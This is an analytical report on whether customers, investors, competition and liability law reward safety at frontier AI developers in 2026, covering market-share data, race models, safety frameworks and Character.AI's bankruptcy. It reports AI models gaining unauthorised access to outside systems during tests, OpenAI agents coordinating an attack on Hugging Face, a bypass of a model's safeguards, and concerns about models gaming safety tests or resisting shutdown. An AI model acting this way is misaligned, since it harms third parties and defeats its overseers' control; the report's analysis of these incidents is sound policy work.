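But Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that Anthropic had already set a record in February, when its share rose by 4.9 points. The government's order came on the second-to-last day of that month, too late to explain the rise. The designation can account only for growth beyond what was already likely. If Anthropic would otherwise have gained another 4.9 points in March, the dispute added 1.4 points, or about 1,000 of Ramp's 70,000 customers, and less if growth would have kept accelerating anyway.

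Even those extra customers may not have been rewarding safety. Some may have admired Anthropic's position on surveillance, and others may have just heard of Claude for the first time.

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for its restrictions on surveillance and weapons, which protect people other than the customer. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic. A presidential memo in June also changed the government's buying rules, requiring vendors to get approval before disabling or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. This limits what a developer can do if it discovers a danger later.

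The Pentagon is an unusual customer, though, and its motives are in dispute. In August a judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech about AI safety. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic's relations with other parts of the government were improving by then, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026).

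### What happened when Anthropic withdrew two models?

The second dispute was about whether Anthropic's own safeguards worked. On 12 June the government ordered the company to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a related model with stronger hacking abilities that only selected customers could use. Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone. It said the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic believed the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

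Kharazian expected this dispute to help Anthropic too, because a government that calls a model too dangerous to use also tells customers that the model is powerful. Customers would then be rewarding capability rather than safety. Those who valued safeguards should, if anything, have been worried that someone had bypassed them.

The boost did not appear in June's figures. Anthropic's share rose by 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 in May, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Its growth had been slowing since March, so the smaller rise isn't good evidence of a penalty either. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and customers could still use the older Opus models, which accounted for most of their spending.

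OpenAI faced similar treatment soon afterwards. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. Since both companies were now subject to government checks, customers had less reason to see either as uniquely dangerous or powerful.

### Did customers react when models broke into other systems?

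Safety failures at Anthropic and OpenAI came to light in the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had communicated and worked together beforehand.

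These failures harmed third parties, but there is no sign in Ramp's data that customers left. Between July and October, the shares of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI each rose by at most about one percentage point. Because both companies had incidents at about the same time, a customer who wanted to punish one had little reason to move to the other. Customers could have moved to a third developer or stopped buying AI, but the share of businesses paying for any AI rose in both September and October, to 56.8%.

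### What do investors reward?

Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until November 2026, so an event study can't measure how investors reacted to the spring and summer disputes. Occasional funding rounds are a rougher measure. By mid-June investors had valued the company at $965 billion. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, July 2026) noted that Anthropic was at odds with the rest of the industry in nearly every policy dispute and was still the world's most valuable startup.

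Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that a week before the share offering, investors had already requested more shares than were available, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That valuation was about 45% higher than in June, even though the summer's break-ins had become public since then.

Investors evidently don't think Anthropic's spending on safety will ruin it. But the price they paid reflects its expected profits, and doesn't show what those profits would be if a company with a different reputation sold the same models. The price also leaves out any harm to the public that Anthropic would never have to pay for.

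Investors in other developers also seem to pay attention to things other than safety. Kharazian reports that shares in SpaceXAI, which now sells the Grok models developed by Elon Musk's xAI, fell after Democratic election victories in November because of Musk's ties to the Trump administration. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai raised over $500 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong, a month after independent reviewers gave it a D for safety.

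### Do developers with better safety grades grow faster?

That D came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from AI and grades the leading developers twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. The table compares each company's score (4.0 is an A) with the share of Ramp's customers that paid it in October, where Ramp published a figure.

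| Developer | Grade | Score | Share of Ramp's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 40.6% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 4.7% (February) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | |

The two companies with the best grades also have the most customers. But xAI's grade fell from a D to an F between December and July, and its share of Ramp's customers rose from under 2% in February to 6.3% in October. Kharazian attributes this growth to a strong programming product, a popular AI agent and plenty of computing power. He thinks SpaceXAI could follow Anthropic's path.

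Only four of these companies have a market share to compare, and their rankings on safety and market share don't exactly match. Even an exact match would occur by chance one time in 24 if safety had no effect on sales. The companies also differ in age, funding, products and computing power, and four cases are too few to adjust for these differences.

The grades are also an imperfect measure of how careful a company is. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and four are about safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. A company can score better on these by publishing more without making its models safer. Rich companies can also afford more testing and research, so success may be a cause of high grades rather than a result. The Future of Life Institute says its evidence stops on 3 June, so the grades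 don't reflect the withdrawn models or the summer's break-ins.

Anthropic's lead is also modest. It received a C+ overall but a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. Reviewers criticised its military work and said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause development.

Chinese developers have few paying customers in Ramp's data, but this is weak evidence that American buyers punish poor safety. In June, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used platforms offering many models, including Chinese ones, up from 4.5% in January. Of these businesses, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies may avoid Chinese models because they worry about data security or politics, or because they prefer more capable models. Companies can also download many Chinese models and run them without paying the developer,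 and Ramp can't detect this use.

### Can believing in safety help a company compete?

Anthropic might benefit from its safety culture even if customers don't care about it. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) starts from the risk that AI models will become interchangeable. Developers would spend billions on a new model, competitors would copy much of what it can do, and customers would switch to cheaper ones. To avoid this, a developer needs its own relationship with users, which means competing hard with other companies that want one, including its partners.

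Thompson argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue customers. Staff who think the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead can see winning customers as part of the mission. The same belief explains how the company could say in April that a model was too dangerous to release, sell a version with safeguards in June and then fight the government over it. Thompson has some sympathy with cynics who call the warnings marketing, but he thinks the company means them.

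Thompson's argument could explain Anthropic's success without any customer paying extra for safety. But the benefit comes from the belief, so a company that was sincerely wrong about how safe it was would compete just as hard. The argument is also hard to test, because other developers, such as SpaceXAI, compete fiercely without any such belief.

Safety may help companies more directly in recruitment. Workers can see much more of how a company operates than customers can, and heavily fined American plants had to pay more to hire them. Some AI researchers might accept less money, or turn down a rival's offer, to work somewhere they consider responsible.

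SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. It put retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. These figures are consistent with the idea that safety attracts staff, but they have other possible explanations. Anthropic was hiring quickly, and its fast-rising valuation gave employees a strong financial reason to join and stay. Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff without promoting itself mainly on safety.

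Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with hiring for and building a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers it inadequate. A company that hires people who care about safety may also see them object or resign when it falls short, as some have at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Can buyers check whether a developer is safe?

A buyer who wanted to pay for safety would need to know which developer provides it. Anthropic publishes more than most. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger of misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". The *Risk Report* also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier,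 so its customers could not have taken it into account.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in an October review that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. That gives buyers little reason to prefer Anthropic, since similar reasoning would apply to any developer whose models are no more capable.

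METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious hidden problem, and a review would find half of such problems, a clean review should lower the buyer's estimate only to about 11%.

Customers know even less than METR, which saw examples that Anthropic left out of its public report. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so a customer who read the public report carefully would have got too favourable an impression. METR itself relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review, although it removed nothing.

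In November, METR got much more access for two assessments of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions may be justified, but they leave buyers relying on METR's judgment.

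Comparing developers is harder still. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI or any Chinese developer. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer project that found large differences in how leading models behave as agents. The worst results came from open-weight models, which anyone can download. A tracker like this could help buyers compare models on safety if its tests predict how models behave in real use.

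Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers don't yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well may only have learned how to pass the test. Outside audits of AI developers could therefore end up checking paperwork rather than safety, as audits may have done in the chemical industry.

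Buyers also need to avoid punishing openness. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are public because Anthropic let METR see its internal report, and a developer that allows no outside review avoids this kind of criticism. A customer who counted published criticisms would probably prefer the most secretive company. Large customers could avoid this by asking every developer for the same outside review before signing a contract. The biggest-spending 1% of businesses have the bargaining power to do so because they provide most of the two leading developers' business revenue.

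## Does the race between AI developers punish caution?

Customers and investors seem to reward AI developers mainly for capable models. A developer that spends longer on safety tests therefore risks losing customers and investors to a rival that releases first. Researchers have modelled this as a race, and the results depend heavily on what the winner gains and who suffers if something goes wrong.

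### What happens in a race to be first?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

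Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ, so a higher μ makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

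| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Taking fewer precautions improves a team's chance of winning, but the extra danger only matters to the team if it wins. When the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each team's chance of winning falls from a half with two teams to a fifth with five, so the danger weighs less in each team's decision.

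Knowledge of rivals can raise the risk because the leader can work out how far to cut safety and still win. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team and chooses a safety level of 0.5, meaning a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. The second team could then win with a safety level just below 0.2, and it would prefer a 20% chance of success to letting the leader win. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety level to 0.3. The second team could now catch up only by dropping all its precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore wins, but with a 70% chance of causing a disaster itself.

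There are exceptions. If e falls to 0.5, the risk for two fully informed teams drops from 42% to 23%. Extra teams can also make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The teams in this model take too little care even though they aren't judgment-proof, since a disaster hurts them as much as anyone. But the model has a single finish line and leaves out customers, courts and regulators. The knowledge that adds to the danger is also about rivals' capabilities, not their safety. Developers already learn a lot about each other's capabilities from published test scores, so the model gives them no reason to hide how careful they are.

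*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms increases total speed and the risk of catastrophe once one of them develops AGI. Above a certain market size, firms race even though developing AGI has a negative expected value for them.

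### When can developers agree to be careful?

If every developer would prefer a slower, safer race, they have a reason to cooperate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out when a developer would do so. Let p be the chance it gives to its rival being careful. Care is the better choice if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Here a is what the developer gets if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only its rival is careful, and d if neither is. Cooperation becomes more likely if p, a or b rises, or if c or d falls.

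In a made-up example, each developer gets 10 if both are careful (a) and 5 if both are careless (d). If only one is careful, it gets 2 (b) and its careless rival gets 12 (c). Both would do better if both were careful, but each gains by being careless whatever the other does. With a penalty of 2.5 for carelessness, being careful is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. With a penalty above 3, being careful is better whatever the rival does, so the developers no longer need to trust each other.

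Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, although they, like AI developers, gain from reaching the market early. Their most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They also noted that being first might not be worth much in AI, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If so, AI developers would face less pressure to cut corners.

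### Do people behave this way?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed decisions by 338 participants recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other, and in each round both chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the opponent did. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were tied.

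A winner that had made unsafe choices could lose everything. If it had been unsafe in every round, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the chance fell in proportion to the share of rounds in which it had been unsafe.

Players have a strong incentive to cut corners just once. Suppose the game lasts the expected nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who are always safe get 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who is unsafe once against an always safe opponent wins the race with only a 10% chance of losing everything, and can expect about 99 points.

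The main predictions failed. Participants were no safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. A group added later, with a maximum of 10%, seems to have been somewhat less safe than the other two. (A figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the regression estimates and the discussion support this one.)

Participants responded more to their opponents' choices. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. The evidence for the title's finding about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated odds rose with a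 larger lead.

These results came from exploratory analysis, and the factors studied explained only a small part of people's choices. The participants were not executives, and they risked harming only themselves. The experiment is reasonable evidence that carelessness can spread by imitation, but it can't show how strong this effect is among AI developers.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports on similar games played by language models. Choices varied with the model, the opponent and the position in the race, and presenting the same game differently could change later play.

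### Could competition make AI safer?

Competition can also encourage safety when accidents seriously harm the companies that use AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that serves several competing firms. For example, travel agencies might use the provider's model in their customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers.

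The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost when training is minimal. The firm adds k units of training data to the provider's n. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that the provider's general data is less useful than the firm's own. A higher β means accidents fall faster with training.

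In Tsoy's model, firms invest more in safety than is best for the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole. Suppose there are five firms, their products are fairly similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β is 1. According to the model's formulas, the firms' AI models then get about 53% more safety training than would maximise total profit.

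But in the same example, they get about 3% less than would be best once customers' gains from lower prices and higher output are included. Even this second standard leaves out harm to customers that the firms don't pay for.

The provider pays for all its training but recovers only part of the benefit through fees, because the firms keep the rest. If the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power, ρ is 0.5, and the firms pay by subscription, the provider buys only about a quarter of the training data that would be best for the industry.

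This underinvestment doesn't always make the product less safe. As long as the firms add some training of their own, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, so total safety stays the same but costs the industry more. If the provider does all the training, though, its underinvestment leads to more accidents.

Tsoy's model covers small, frequent errors and excludes catastrophes. The main version also assumes that the provider isn't liable for accidents and that they don't damage its reputation. In an extension, Tsoy shows that dividing existing liability between the provider and the firms changes only the fees, because the provider passes its share on to the firms.

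Tsoy's model differs from a race mainly in that nobody gains by releasing first. Another extension allows several providers, but each firm starts out matched with one, and switching is costly. Competition then lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. Those assumptions remove most of the pressure to cut back on safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. Both models can be right if competition improves protection against errors that embarrass customers but weakens protection against disasters.

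### Promises that depend on rivals

In their safety frameworks, developers say how they would respond to a less careful rival. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, though most measures to manage AI risks remain voluntary.

Each of the three leading American developers has reserved the right to do less if others do less:

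- **Anthropic**, in October 2024, said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.
- **Google DeepMind**, in February 2025, said its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".
- **OpenAI**, in April 2025, said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

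These clauses have some logic, because if criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second model that offers the same help adds less harm. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. The clauses resemble a strategy in Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis, in which a player starts safe and then copies its opponent. Their simulations favoured that strategy when the maximum risk was 90%, but players did better by always being unsafe when it was 10%.

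Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause development. Its original policy had required a pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

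Time magazine reported that under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This fits the race model, in which a bigger lead lets a team take more care. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

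The frameworks have not all become weaker, as the table shows.

| Developer and date | Weakened | Kept or strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability, and added the clause about rivals | Kept the rule that high-risk models need adequate safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded some insiders from the threats its security must withstand | Kept the commitment to pause |
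| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | | Added harmful manipulation, and models that might resist being shut down |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause | Added a safety roadmap, risk reports and rules for outside review |

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation, so the companies don't simply copy each other's cuts.

Competition is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather blame its rivals than its own ambitions for weakening a promise. Anthropic wasn't losing customers when it dropped its pledge. Its share of Ramp's business customers rose by a record amount that month. But a leader with close rivals can feel pressure. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone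 without regulators' involvement.

Breaking a promise can make later cooperation harder. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all developers' safety commitments worthless. In Askell and colleagues' terms, p, the probability a developer assigns to others cooperating, has fallen. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they can still revise it if they publish and explain the change.

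### What does a delay cost?

A delay hurts a developer more when its nearest rival is close behind. If a model would lead the market for four months before a rival overtook it, a two-month delay loses half of that time. If the model would lead for two years, the same delay loses only a twelfth.

Google announced a capable chatbot model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it widely, partly because the company worried about its own reputation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, which attracted about 100 million users within two months. Google then planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, according to the New York Times. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual mistake, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have punished Google as much for being late as for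 being careless.

Anthropic also had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back until March 2023. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the chance to become the best-known chatbot company, although nobody can know whether Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. The delay did OpenAI little visible harm, because no rival had released anything as capable.

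Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's count of business customers in spring 2026, while withholding a model with strong hacking abilities from general sale. The restriction may still have reduced its sales, but customers could buy its other models.

A developer loses less from a delay if its rivals have to wait too, as when the government held up models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-2026. A rule that applies to every developer can therefore reduce what each one loses by being cautious, though customers still have to wait.

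### Dismissals and resignations

Competition can also affect how developers treat their safety staff. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.

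Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said it had investigated and found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

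OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the researchers did, so outsiders can't tell whether it was protecting trade secrets, punishing caution or both. But the three feared that messages about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, the firings could also hinder cooperation between developers, which depends on employees being able to talk to outside evaluators and other companies.

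Other staff left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports, a news site, says OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

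When employees resign, a developer can lose expertise and find it harder to recruit. Its culture can also become less careful if the most worried people leave.

### Are careful developers replaced, or do they change?

Little evidence suggests that competition is driving careful developers out of business. Anthropic had the best safety grade in 2026 and gained business customers quickly. Under the growth rule from the two-firm example, careless firms gain share only if their extra growth exceeds their extra risk of a ruinous accident. No frontier developer has had such an accident yet.

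There is stronger evidence for adaptation, in which a company stays in the race but changes its policy. Google accepted more risk after ChatGPT's success, and Anthropic cited competition when it gave up its commitment to pause.

The penalty for caution is hard to measure from sales. Suppose a developer would lose a tenth of its customers if it paused for six months. If it expects this loss and doesn't pause, it keeps those customers, and the penalty never appears in its sales.

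## Who would pay for a frontier AI disaster?

A frontier developer that caused a disaster would bear the loss only if its victims could win in court and the developer or its insurer had the money to pay them.

### What does a victim have to prove?

In the United States, most of these claims fall under state law. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. Trout notes that in practice, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. If every developer skips the same precaution, a victim will struggle to show that skipping it was careless.

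A victim can also claim that the product was defective, often by pointing to a safer design the company could have used. But American courts are still deciding whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue such a claim against Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The two sides later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

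The victims of a frontier AI disaster might never have used the model. If a criminal used it to attack a hospital, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm. The victims would have to show that the developer should have foreseen and prevented the misuse. American courts also rarely compensate bystanders for purely financial losses. A shop that lost a week's sales because an attack shut down its payment company might get nothing.

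Two US Senate bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes their models make when professionals such as doctors use them, as long as the developers publish certain information about the models and don't act recklessly. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027.

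The European Union is about to make some claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while they control the software (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

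The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes. The directive wouldn't help those customers. It will, however, make a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable if the agent injures someone. The directive also depends on national laws, and five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

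Because the directive covers products on the market, it may not apply to a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have drawn attention to this problem. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over carelessness, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the European Parliament's centrist parties were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

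### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Several families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence, or showed children sexual content. The company had settled five cases earlier that year, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

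Character.AI would probably have failed even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the Character.AI chief executive's statement to the court. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Even if revenue had returned to that peak and the company had paid no lawyers, it would have lost over $4 million a month. The company said that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that its business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

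The lawsuits may still have harmed Character.AI beyond its legal bills. Other AI developers have survived large losses because investors kept funding them, and investors may have been reluctant to fund a company facing claims of unknown size. Character.AI also stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and probably lost some business as a result. That restriction is a clearer effect of the lawsuits than the bankruptcy is.

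In August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire back its founders. Most of that went to shareholders, much of it before the families sued. Garcia sued both Character.AI and Google two months after the deal. Google joined the settlement, so at least some of the families had a richer company to pursue.

Anyone with an unsettled claim against Character.AI now has to compete with its other creditors. The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bidder for the platform offered over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

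The service will continue if the court approves the sale. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts, though the company says it will not transfer accounts belonging to under-18s. Buyers in such sales can usually take over a business without its old debts. A lawsuit can therefore help end a company while its product continues under another owner.

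### How large a loss could a leading developer pay?

Trout asked whether AI developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, which he considered the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main assets were their technology and staff. They could pay only if investors gave them more money after the disaster.

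Those figures are out of date. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but by November 2026 investors were offering to buy its shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A $20 billion bill would be 1.4% of that. The table compares larger losses with that valuation. The third row is a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, which Trout cites. The fourth is an estimate of the cost of COVID-19 by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, which gives an idea of what a pandemic could cost if someone started one with a model's help.

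| Event | Estimated loss | Compared with $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, large US companies only | $5.4 billion | 0.4% |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, cost to BP | About $65 billion | 5% |
| Major cyberattack on a payment system | $3.5 trillion over five years | 2.5 times as much |
| COVID-19 in the US | About $16 trillion | 11 times as much |

A company worth $1.4 trillion would become judgment-proof well before the damages it owed reached that figure. Its value consists mostly of the profits investors expect, which would shrink after a disaster. If the shares fell by half, the company could pay at most about $700 billion, even if it gave every share to the victims. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. At that figure, about 50,000 deaths would use up the $700 billion. Courts often award less, so the company might survive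 a larger disaster, but then the victims' families would bear more of the loss.

A precaution that cut the yearly chance of a $16 trillion pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $16 billion a year to the public, but at most $1.4 billion a year to the developer's owners.

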